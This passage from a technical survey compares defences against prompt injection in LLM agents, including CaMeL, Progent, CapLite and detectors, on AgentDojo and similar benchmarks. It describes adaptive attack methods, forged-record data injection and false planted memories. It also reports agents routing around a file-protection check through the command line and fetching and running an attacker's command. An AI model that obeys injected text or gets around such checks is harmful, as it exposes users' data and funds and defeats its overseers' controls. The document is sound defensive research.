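| Progent* | 15 open models, AgentDojo | 16.7 → 4.9 | 59.4 → 43.8 | 2.3× tokens |
| IPIGuard* | Same | 16.7 → 3.1 | 59.4 → 40.1 | 2.2× tokens |
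| DRIFT* | Same | 16.7 → 1.5 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.0× tokens |
| CaMeL* | Same | 16.7 → 0.1 | 59.4 → 24.9 | 3.3× tokens |
| CapLite* | Same | 16.7 → 0.0 | 59.4 → 28.1 | 0.6× tokens |
| Progent | Designers' test, AgentDojo | 39.9 → 1.0 | — | — |
| CaMeL | Designers' test, AgentDojo | — | 84 → 77 | 2.8× input tokens |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo, six templates | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 | 1.6× time |
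| PACE | gpt-5.6-luna, AgentDojo, worst attack group | 100 → 8.1 | 73.8 → 72.1 | — |
| ROPE | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 49.6 → 0.3 | 46.7 → 36.7 | — |
| FIDES | gpt-5.6-luna, WASP, worst attack group | 4.8 → 23.8 | 86.9 → 59.5 | — |
| CapScope | qwen3.5-flash, coding tasks | 62.7 → 4.0 | 96.0 → 90.7, with injections present | 2.2× time |

Only the five starred rows are comparable with one another. In the other rows, the change from the undefended agent is more informative than the final figure. CaMeL's two rows show how much the model matters. CaMeL lost 7 points of utility in its designers' test and more than 34 in Xu and colleagues' test, which used mostly small models.

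In the starred rows, the safer defences generally completed fewer tasks. Progent admitted 676 attacks and completed the most tasks of the five, while CaMeL admitted 20 and completed the fewest. CapLite admitted none, completed slightly more tasks than CaMeL on average, and used less than a fifth as many tokens. On Gemma-4-12B, however, CaMeL completed 55.5 percent of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0 percent, because that model usually wrote working programs and CapLite can't loop over records or branch on their content.

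An average can also hide the fact that a defence blocks attacks by stopping the agent from doing its tasks. With DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four models, but each model completed fewer than 10 percent of tasks under attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, more attacks succeeded with Progent (38) and IPIGuard (71) than with no defence (33). The checks ran correctly in these cases, but the plans and policies they enforced permitted what the attacker wanted.

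CapLite's low utility is more likely to come from making the model commit to a plan before it reads any data than from small models planning badly. Xu and colleagues attribute most of it to bad planning, since 43 percent of failures on clean tasks involved a plan with missing or wrong writes, and only 8 percent resulted mainly from an unanswered request for confirmation. But Qwen3.5-9B completed 93.8 percent of clean tasks with no defence, when it could look at the data first, so it isn't simply bad at planning. It completed 27.8 percent with CapLite and 32.0 percent with CaMeL, which also makes the model plan before reading anything.

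Relaxing CapLite's rules recovers little of this loss. When Xu and colleagues removed its final check for eight of the models, clean completion rose from 25.6 to 31.2 percent, but 106 of 7,432 attacks got through. Allowing the planner to add writes after reading tool output raised completion to only 27.7 percent and let 53 attacks through.

### How far security depends on the policy writer

Each model in this comparison wrote the rules for its own defence, and with Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, most models wrote rules that let attacks through. Progent's policies also blocked 25 to 77 percent of the write calls agents attempted under attack, depending on the model. The same policy can, for example, permit a payment to the attacker and refuse the email the user asked for.

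On 8 of the 15 models, CaMeL's programs failed to run in more than 15 percent of episodes. When a program doesn't run, the user's task fails, but so does the attack. A mistake in Progent's policy, however, can help the attacker directly, because the policy determines what the code may allow.

The 15-model comparison doesn't clearly show that better models write better policies, although Shi and colleagues' results with GPT-4o are consistent with that idea. Qwen3.5-9B completed more clean tasks than any other model, but its Progent policies admitted 74 attacks, compared with 114 with no defence. Qwen3.6-35B completed slightly fewer clean tasks, and its policies admitted only 22 attacks, compared with 211 with no defence. Across all the models, Xu and colleagues found no significant relationship between capability and the rate of bad policies or programs, but with 15 models they could easily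 have missed a moderate one.

ROPE allows a cleaner test because researchers can replace the router that writes its policy without changing the agent. On AgentDyn, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, 1.6 percent with GPT-4o-mini, 1.7 percent with gpt-oss-20b, and 5.8 percent with Gemini-3-Flash. Over 60 tasks, Opus loosened two of ROPE's default rules, while Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67. Gemini-3-Flash did worse than GPT-4o-mini despite being much newer, so a developer can't safely rely on general ability when choosing a model to write the policy.

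Ma and colleagues then had code discard any change that loosened a default rule, so the only harm a poor router could do was to prevent some of the user's tasks from being completed. No attack succeeded with any of the four routers. However, the three cheaper routers supported only 15.0 to 18.3 percent of clean tasks, compared with 36.7 percent for unrestricted Opus.

ToolFence's results suggest that the model writing an agent's permissions policy doesn't have to be a frontier model. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and reviewed the permissions for all four agent models in its tests, and no AgentDojo attack succeeded against any of them. Code also replaced parts of GPT-4.1-mini's output with values from a trusted description of the tools. It is therefore safer for a developer to use a separate model to write the policy and have code limit how permissive that policy can be. A more capable policy writer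 can still improve utility, and this kind of design reduces the damage from its mistakes.

### What a fixed attack set leaves out

A low attack success rate may come from the model instead of the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Even a defence that did nothing would look excellent on that agent. The low rate doesn't show that the model is safe either, because the standard attack template has been public since 2024 and developers can train their models to resist it.

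Similarly, a filter may do well because it has learned to recognise the template's wording, which an attacker can change. The hundreds of cases in a fixed set differ mainly in the user's task and the attacker's goal, while the wording around the goal stays the same, so a large set doesn't necessarily cover a wide variety of attacks.

None of the 13,935 attack attempts against CapLite succeeded. If the attempts were independent draws from the attacks an agent will meet, this would put the true success rate below about 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the sample size helps little, because the attempts are the same 929 cases repeated on 15 models, all with one template. CapLite's design is a better reason to believe the result, since it prevents injected text from adding a write or choosing its recipient. The benchmark confirms that the code behaved as designed, and a check of 25,452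 logged runs found no violation.

The benchmark's choice of attack goals also limits what the score shows. An injection can still change the times in CapLite's writes, but no scored attack succeeded, so evidently none of the goals could be reached that way. A system can therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo and still allow the false meeting time in the running example, a misleading description, or a false answer to the user.

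### What AutoDojo changes

AutoDojo keeps the tasks and goals of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but generates new injections for each defended agent, starting from known attacks. A separate model, Gemini-3.1-Pro in the main experiments, reviews which injections succeeded, proposes reasons why the others failed and writes a new one. AutoDojo then runs the new injection on several user tasks that involve the same piece of content and counts the successes. After six rounds, it keeps the best generated injection. The only feedback the model receives is whether attacks succeed, and it isn't told which defence the agent uses.

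Six rounds weakened several filters. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, rose from zero to 28.0 percent. Against another filter, DataFilter, it rose from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. These filters had also removed useful text, and PIGuard had reduced the agent's clean completions by a quarter to a half. In an evaluation that used only the fixed attack, PIGuard would have appeared to provide complete protection in exchange for that loss.

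Rewording the attacks helped much less against defences that check values and their origins. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five agent models. ROPE also resisted reworded attacks well. DRIFT was weaker because it relies partly on a model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and new wording can influence that judgement. Rewording at least doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on three agent models, although the rate stayed below 10 percent.

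The generated attacks aren't always stronger than the fixed one. AutoDojo has to produce an injection that differs from all its starting examples, so it sometimes scores lower against a weak defence that a known attack beats. The higher of the two scores is the better estimate of an agent's vulnerability.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Fully specified requests name the action and every value, such as a new home address. Other requests name the action but leave a value to be found, such as a request to pay a bill in a file. The most open requests leave the action itself to the content, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5 percent of the time on these open requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 percent for the other two groups. A benchmark's overall score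 therefore depends on its mix of tasks, and a benchmark made up mainly of precise requests will make an agent look safer than it would be with an ordinary user.

The meeting request belongs in the middle group because the user names the action but the stranger's email supplies the time. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11 percent in all three groups, under both fixed and generated attacks. On many of the open requests, however, Progent and DRIFT did so by permitting only read-only tools, which prevents the agent from paying the attacker but also from carrying out most of a to-do list.

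## Experiments on labels that only the model reads

AutoDojo's reworded attacks weakened filters more than they weakened checks on values, because a filter has to recognise an attack from its text. Other defences that leave the decision to a model have the same weakness. They remain popular because a developer can add them without rebuilding the agent, sometimes by putting one extra sentence in the prompt.

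### How these defences work

Without a typed envelope or enforced checks, the email agent's planner reads the stranger's whole email and can call every tool. The developer then has to get a model to ignore the order to forward the inbox.

*Spotlighting* (2024) wraps the email in delimiters, tags it or encodes it so that the model can distinguish outside text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the email, in case the email has diverted the model from it. With either technique, the planner still reads the injected instruction, and nothing outside the model stops the planner from following it.

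*Instruction-hierarchy training* teaches the model to respect the ranking of roles and leaves the prompt unchanged. A defence called StruQ uses *structured queries*, which put the request and the data in separate slots. Separate slots alone don't keep the model from obeying instructions in the data, so StruQ also trains it to ignore them, using examples with instructions planted in the data slot.

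A *detector* is a separate model that classifies the email before the planner reads it. If the detector classifies the email as an injection, ordinary code withholds it from the planner. The code relies on the detector's classification, so the attacker only has to fool the detector.

Some of these defences do badly even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, which has instruction-hierarchy training, where existing attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time on one benchmark and 75 percent on another. The detector Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69 percent of the attacks on another benchmark. It missed all of them once attackers adapted to it using only separator tokens.

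### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) carried out the best-known test of such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They designed attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. In each round of an automated attack, the attacker produced candidate texts, scored them against the defended model and used the scores to produce better ones. One version used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. Another used a language model to repeatedly alter the most successful candidates. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

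| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Above 95% for each, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt, mainly against jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a data slot | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer legitimate instructions | 96%, compared with 2% for fixed attacks |
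| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model mainly against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

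Each defence was tested on a different benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank them, but the ways they failed are more informative. Many successful attacks on prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as something the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the model is already treating the attacker's task as part of that request. Attacks on the trained models mostly imitated system-level text. Many successful attacks on the detectors looked like ordinary business notes, which a detector can't block without also blocking legitimate mail.

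MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. The attacks got past it by triggering the call only in the run with the user's original request.

The results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and didn't try to measure the resources an attack needs. Their search against the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't normally see. This may partly explain why they reached a 71 percent success rate against PIGuard while AutoDojo reached 28 percent, although the two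 tests also used different agent models.

Human competitors, who had much less feedback, produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. In a subset of the scenarios, at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks.

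### Repeated attempts on commercial models

Developers of large commercial models have since trained them much more heavily against injection, and some now publish success rates for repeated attempts. In a 2025 test, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 to 63.0 percent over a hundred attempts. Some competing models had rates as high as 92 percent. Narisetty and colleagues describe the test as agentic coding, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* presents it as a general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan.

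The table gives figures from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

| Model and date of card | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Constrained coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
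| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The February figures reported by VentureBeat show how much the result depends on where the agent works. The same model resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker could keep trying. VentureBeat also reported that, in the May card, most of the browser agent's protection came from safeguards added around the model rather than the model alone.

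The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result for Opus 5 and puts Opus 4.8 at 5.5 percent on the Gray Swan test. Schneier (2026) quotes a comparison in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* in which other developers' models did worse. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Muse Spark, 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4 and 43.9 percent against smaller versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, which is more often than attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts.

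These figures are good evidence of progress within a single test but are hard to compare across tests. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attackers with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. The newer Opus 4.8 had a rate almost four times as high in its own browser test, probably because the attacks had become stronger. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, so its results are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new attack or an attack through a web page.

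A low rate also doesn't limit what a better attacker could do. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but even after 6,000 attempts failed in a test, he advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. For the email agent, a model like Opus 5 would make the stranger's order much less likely to succeed, but if the order succeeded and nothing else restricted the agent, the stranger would get the entire inbox.

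### Warning labels on messages between agents

Advisory labels are easier to study when the model and the attack stay the same and only the label changes. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in October on messages sent over A2A, a protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another. Han uses "envelope" broadly to mean the context around a message. The experiment didn't involve typed envelopes, and no code enforced the labels.

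An attacking agent asked a target agent to install a tool that would connect back to the attacker and send out a decoy file. Han combined three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes) with five commercial models from Chinese developers. The weak label only identified the message as an A2A message. The strong label added a warning to treat the message as untrusted and not to follow instructions in it, and the system prompt repeated the warning. Han ran each combination of program, model and label 40 times, and in half of those runs the attacker added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. The main experiment had 1,200 runs in total.

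The table shows how often the model failed to refuse, whether or not the attack then succeeded. The runs without a label come from a separate batch.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, forged origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | — | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label reduced failures by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code, two to four times as much as the weak label. A single forged line removed much of that benefit on Claude Code, where the strong label did no better against forgery than the weak one. On OpenClaw, forgery did not significantly change the strong label's effect. Failures depended on the model at least as much as on the program. With the strong label and no forgery, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-max refused every time, while Kimi-k2.7-code failed to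 refuse in 61.7 percent of runs.

A failure to refuse didn't always lead to a leak. The model failed to refuse in 591 of the 1,200 runs, and a tool gate, a sandbox or some other mechanism in the agent program stopped 234 of those attacks. The decoy file leaked in 340 runs.

Han also gave agents running DeepSeek-v4-pro a memory of how a similar task had gone. Across four setups, these agents failed to refuse in 40.0 percent of runs with no memory, 81.2 percent with a memory of success and 6.2 percent with a memory of failure. With the strong label on Claude Code, a memory of success raised the failure rate from 10 to 80 percent.

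Han concludes that memories matter more than labels, but the evidence is mixed. Average results with the two kinds of memory differed by 75 points, which is more than the strong label's effect, but neither kind moved the average more than about 41 points from its level in the runs with no memory. The experiment does clearly show that a memory can cancel most of a label's benefit.

The size of the label's benefit is also uncertain. When Han compared the weak label with no label on the same day, the label reduced failures by 10 and 17 points, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The reductions in the main results were 15 and 32 points. Han therefore treats only the direction of the effect as reliable. The attack wasn't adaptive either. It used the same forged line every time, and an attacker who could test many lines would presumably do better.

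The strong label also interfered with legitimate requests. In one test, another agent asked the target to register a harmless calculator service. On Claude Code, GLM-5.3 completed this task every time without the label and never with it. DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 95 to 15 percent, mostly because Claude Code's protection for sensitive files blocked the change. MiniMax-M3 still completed the task every time, but in several runs it used the command line to get around this protection. The protection was an enforced check, but it didn't cover every route to the file.

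### What makes a label work

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), a follow-up in November, examined which parts of a label help. In its experiments, the attacker has already installed a malicious tool with an innocent description and, in some runs, planted a memory that the user approved it. He never sends the agent a message. The user then asks for a routine system check, and the agent decides whether to call the tool. Han tested three agent programs with three models, for 180 runs per condition.

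Without a label or a memory, the agents failed to refuse in 90.6 percent of runs. A strong label in the tool's description cut this to 9.4 percent, but adding the false memory raised it to 61.7 percent. With both the label and the false memory, the rate varied widely by model, from 16.7 percent for GLM-5.3 to 78.3 percent for MiniMax-M3 and 90.0 percent for DeepSeek-v4-pro. Adding a statement that the memory was unverified reduced the overall rate to 4.4 percent.

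Han then compared three labels on Claude Code, with 60 runs for each. The strong label required the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it and to refuse if it couldn't. The model failed to refuse in 10.0 percent of runs with this label, 86.7 percent with a label that required only a check of where the tool came from, and 96.7 percent with a placeholder of the same length as the strong label. Length therefore doesn't explain the strong label's success.

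The comparison suggests that a warning about origin does little unless it also gives the model something useful to check. The refusal part of the label, which Han calls "default denial", is a sentence asking the model to refuse. Unlike an enforced default-deny check, it doesn't block the tool if the model calls it anyway. The method also depends on the model's ability to read and understand the tool's code. Han didn't test disguised code or an attacker who adapted to the label.

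When the agents could choose between a malicious tool and a harmless one, the strong label cut calls to the malicious tool from 82.2 to 2.2 percent of runs, but it also cut calls to the harmless tool from 82.8 to 38.3 percent. With the label, the agents used neither tool in most runs and did the work through the command line, so the label steered them away from both tools instead of helping them pick the safe one.

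A label that leads the model to inspect a tool can also create a new risk, because the model then reads more of the attacker's text while it can still act on it. Han gave the agents a task that they could complete only with a malicious tool. The label reduced leaks to the attacker from 100 to 1.7 percent of runs, but in 76.1 percent of runs sensitive information still ended up somewhere it shouldn't, such as the agent's reply or a file on the same machine. In some runs, the agent read the tool's code, found where it fetched the attacker's command, and then fetched and ran the command itself.

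### When attacker text passes for trusted data

All the attacks discussed so far try to get a model to follow an instruction or use a malicious tool. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., July 2026) describes attacks that falsify the facts an agent relies on without changing the user's task.

Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar only if the request comes from Alice. The mail tool returns a record with a `sender` field, which the mail service fills in, and a `body` field, which the sender writes. A stranger writes a body that imitates the format of a second record, with Alice as its sender. An ordinary parser finds one email from a stranger, but a language model may interpret the same record as two emails, one of them from Alice, and add the meeting.

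Choi and colleagues express the difference formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text. In the usual attack, a model $M$ behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

$$M\big(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \,\|\, D_A)\big) \approx M\big(I \,\|\, D_A,\,(D_T,\;D_U)\big).$$

In *agent data injection*, the model behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data:

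$$M\big(I,\,(D_T,\;D_U \,\|\, D_A)\big) \approx M\big(I,\,(D_T \,\|\, D_A,\;D_U)\big).$$

Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't prevent this, because the stranger's email contains no instruction. Escaping is the standard way to stop a parser from treating punctuation inside a field as structure. It doesn't reliably prevent this attack, because a model reads the record as text and can mistake even a rough imitation for the real format.

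In tests on JSON, a record format many tools use, the attack succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On simplified web pages, where the attacker imitated a button, it succeeded 33.3 to 100 percent of the time. Removing all punctuation that could be mistaken for structure cut success on JSON to at most 3.0 percent, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. Accuracy on ordinary questions about the JSON records fell from more than 81 percent to between 68 and 72 percent.

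Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real products. It made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click buttons that an attacker had chosen, and it made coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, treat a stranger's comment as advice from a project's maintainer. The coding agents asked the user for approval before running a command, but their explanation repeated the false attribution, so a user could easily approve the command.

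The researchers then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested several defences on an agent running GPT-5.2. For comparison, they also ran 935 ordinary instruction injections, which succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, and 0.2 percent of the time with no added defence.

| Defence | What it does | Success of data injection | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 49.1% | 86.5% |
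| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injections in the input | 50.0% | — |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% | — |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading data | 40.7% | — |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the reader | 25.0% | — |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% | — |
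| Progent | Restricts tools and arguments | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks information in the program's choices | 0% | 36.5% |

Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped the attacks, but with it the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as with no defence. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the instruction injections but none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck missed attacks because the agent's actions did match the user's request, given what the agent believed about the data.

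Enforced checks reduced the damage but had gaps. Progent's policies blocked an attack only if they restricted the argument that the attacker had falsified. CaMeL's normal mode should have done better, but its code dropped the provenance labels when the reader extracted values from a tool's output. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug, so the 23.1 percent applies only to that version of the software and doesn't show what correct tracking could achieve. They didn't test FIDES or type-directed privilege separation.

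### Fields that code reads and fields that a model infers

In the meeting request from Alice, code that reads the `sender` field gets the address that the mail service supplied, whatever the stranger wrote in the body. If the application instead puts the whole record into the planner's context, the boundary between the fields is only punctuation in a longer text, and the planner has to infer where the body ends. A structured format doesn't prevent this, because it protects only programs that parse it.

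The safe design is therefore to have code compare the `sender` field with Alice's address before any model reads the email. The controller can give the planner the result as a Boolean. Letting the reader fill in a "from Alice" field in the typed envelope would be a mistake, because a wrong guess could still pass the type check. CaMeL without policies fails in much the same way.

Randomised names fall between labels that only the model reads and labels that code uses. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent from OpenAI, resisted the false buttons because it gives each element on a page an unpredictable identifier, which the planner must supply so that code can find the element. In tests on simplified web pages, the attack never succeeded when the attacker couldn't guess the identifier, but it succeeded at least 60 percent of the time when the attacker guessed it. As with a capability, the protection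 depended on the attacker being unable to forge the identifier.

Random codes in field names gave weaker protection on AgentDojo because no program checked them when the planner read a record. The attacks that still worked mostly added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a transaction history. When the user asked for the total, the model counted the false payment even though its field names had the wrong code. A program adding up the amounts from the bank's own records would have left it out.

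## Tests of enforced checks against attackers who know them

Adaptive attacks broke twelve model-side defences by searching for text that a model would accept. An enforced check can still block an action after the attacker has fooled the planner, so the attacker also needs a route to the goal that the check doesn't block. A fair test therefore has to try such routes.

### What is left for the attacker

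An attacker who knows the checks can try to do harm through calls that the policy permits. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an extreme case from new runs of CaMeL with its data-flow rules switched off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that called whichever tool each instruction named, so anyone who could write to the file could choose the agent's actions. With the rules switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the new tests, but a milder version of the problem remains. In CaMeL's original evaluation, one of the two successful injections changed a payment that the user had told the agent to make according to a document. CaMeL's designers consider this case outside their threat model.

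The attacker can also try to make the policy or the provenance labels wrong. Li and colleagues found an example when they tested the monitor in their system, ToolFence, separately from the agent. They collected calls that an agent had proposed and added others that came at the wrong stage of a task or reused a spent permission. A check on tool names alone accepted 254 of the 285 unauthorised calls, while the full monitor accepted five. All five came from one banking task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, a check on its origin couldn't catch the fraud.

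Finally, the checking code may have a fault. CaMeL's interpreter dropped labels in one set of tests, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes another gap. Suppose a program sets a message's recipient to the user's manager and changes it only if an email meets some condition. If the email doesn't meet the condition, the interpreter may leave the recipient labelled as trusted, even though the email's sender determined which recipient the program used. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) also shows that a check protects the user only if the check and the program that runs the call interpret the call the same way.

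### Progent under an adaptive attack

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested the model that updates Progent's policy, which is the part of Progent that an email can influence most directly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, powered the agent and also wrote and updated the policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace applications and paired each task with every attacker goal for that application. They left out the travel application because the model got into extremely long loops there. Progent ran in its default configuration, which lets updates widen the policy.

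Their adaptive attack tried to get the updating model to permit the attacker's action by presenting it as a harmless step that the user had already authorised. They ran the whole study three times on the same cases. The table gives the average attack success rate for each application, followed by the overall averages.

| Condition | Banking | Slack | Workspace | Mean attack success | Mean tasks completed |
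|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the success of the standard attack to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the standard one. But under the standard attack, task completion also fell from 47.5 to 20.8 percent on Slack and from 56.3 to 28.5 percent in the workspace, although it didn't change in banking. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because of the calls that write and update the policy.

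The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the policy model also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They didn't try the attack on the undefended agent, which would have helped to check this. If it rarely worked there either, Progent's low attack success rate would be weak evidence that Progent stops the attack.

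The numbers are also small. The subsample has 160 cases per run, and the percentages correspond to 17 successful standard attacks and 13 successful adaptive attacks on Progent across all three runs. In banking, successes rose from four to eight. Repeating the same cases shows that the result is reproducible but doesn't cover new situations. The workspace cases contribute nothing to the comparison because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. In the run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, it read the injected order in a calendar event but answered only the user's question.

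This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because it comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model and has not been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues also have an interest in a favourable result, since they work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle as Progent. They acknowledge the test's limits and say that an optimised attack, or one confined to authorised actions, could still succeed.

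Shi and colleagues had already attacked Progent's policy updates, using GPT-4o and accepting every expansion of the policy. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the attacks succeeded between about 0.5 and 4.2 percent of the time. The similar results from two very different models are mildly reassuring. The rates may be low partly because the same injected text has to get both the policy model to widen the policy and the agent to use the new permission. But both teams targeted the policy updates, so neither tested whether an attacker could do harm without changing the policy.

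These rates also may not apply to other agents. In the PACE experiments by Li and colleagues, one fixed attack succeeded 69 percent of the time against Progent with gpt-5.6-luna. Their adaptation of Progent may explain some of that success, but a result on Qwen2.5-7B can't rule out a similar failure on a stronger model.

### Searching for an attack that works

The PACE paper also reports an automated search for successful injections, which tests persistence better than a single hand-written attack. For each of 30 AgentDojo cases, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started from a standard injection and wrote four new versions per round. It could see which tool calls the agent had proposed, whether PACE had blocked them and which requirement they had failed. Each search stopped at the first success or after 50 attempts.

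The search succeeded in 21 of the 30 cases without a defence, and in nine of those the first success came from text the search had written. It never succeeded against PACE. The agent proposed the attacker's call 157 times and PACE blocked it every time, so this test, unlike the Progent test, clearly separates the effect of the check from the model's own resistance to injection. With only 30 cases, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for the search's success rate against PACE extends to 11.4 percent.

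A bigger limitation is how Li and colleagues chose the cases. They first compared the attacker's calls with the user's request in all 629 AgentDojo cases. The request didn't authorise the attacker's calls in 375 cases, and the search used only cases from this group. The other 254, including 84 of the 144 banking cases, passed this check, though another of PACE's requirements might have stopped them. The search also left out banking altogether. The result is good evidence that PACE reliably refuses calls outside the user's authority, but it doesn't show what an attacker can do within that authority.

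*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) shows more clearly how much depends on the policy. Its agents use diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a text in parallel instead of writing one token at a time. Code enforces the policy while the model generates its output, so the model can't produce a forbidden call. The attacker knows about the defence, observes what the agent does and revises the injection within a fixed number of attempts.

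When the researchers supplied ideal policies, no attack succeeded in any of four applications on either of two model families, although the same attacker compromised the undefended agents. When a language model chose the policies, the attacker succeeded in about 10 percent of banking scenarios and in none of the others. The policy was fixed before the attack began, so the attacker couldn't have corrupted it and must have found actions that the policy should have blocked from the start. Fixed attacks had found fewer of these mistakes, so a benchmark that uses only fixed attacks can make a policy look stricter than it is.

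An attacker who had read the policy could target its gaps directly, whereas this attacker and AutoDojo both had to find them by trial and error.

### Attacks written for a particular design

Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks specifically for CapLite and ran them on eight models. One tries to make the agent fetch an attacker's web address with a read-only tool, because a design that restricts only writes would not block this. The other plants a record that matches the user's description of the item they want. If a user asked to move "the budget meeting", for example, the attacker could add a second event with that name and hope the agent picked it.

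| Attack | No defence | Progent | IPIGuard | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the attacker's address | 85 of 168 | 21 of 168 | 69 of 168 | 0 of 168 | 0 of 168 |
| Planting a matching record | 49 of 104 | 32 of 104 | 43 of 104 | 2 of 104 | 0 of 104 |

CapLite stopped both attacks because the user's request contained neither the attacker's address nor the planted record's identifier, which is true however the attacks are worded. But nobody optimised the attacks, and neither used the fields CapLite leaves open, such as message text and dates, to do harm. Xu and colleagues didn't design the attacks for the other defences, but the matching record still worked against Progent in almost a third of cases, presumably because its policies often couldn't distinguish the record the user meant from a similar one.

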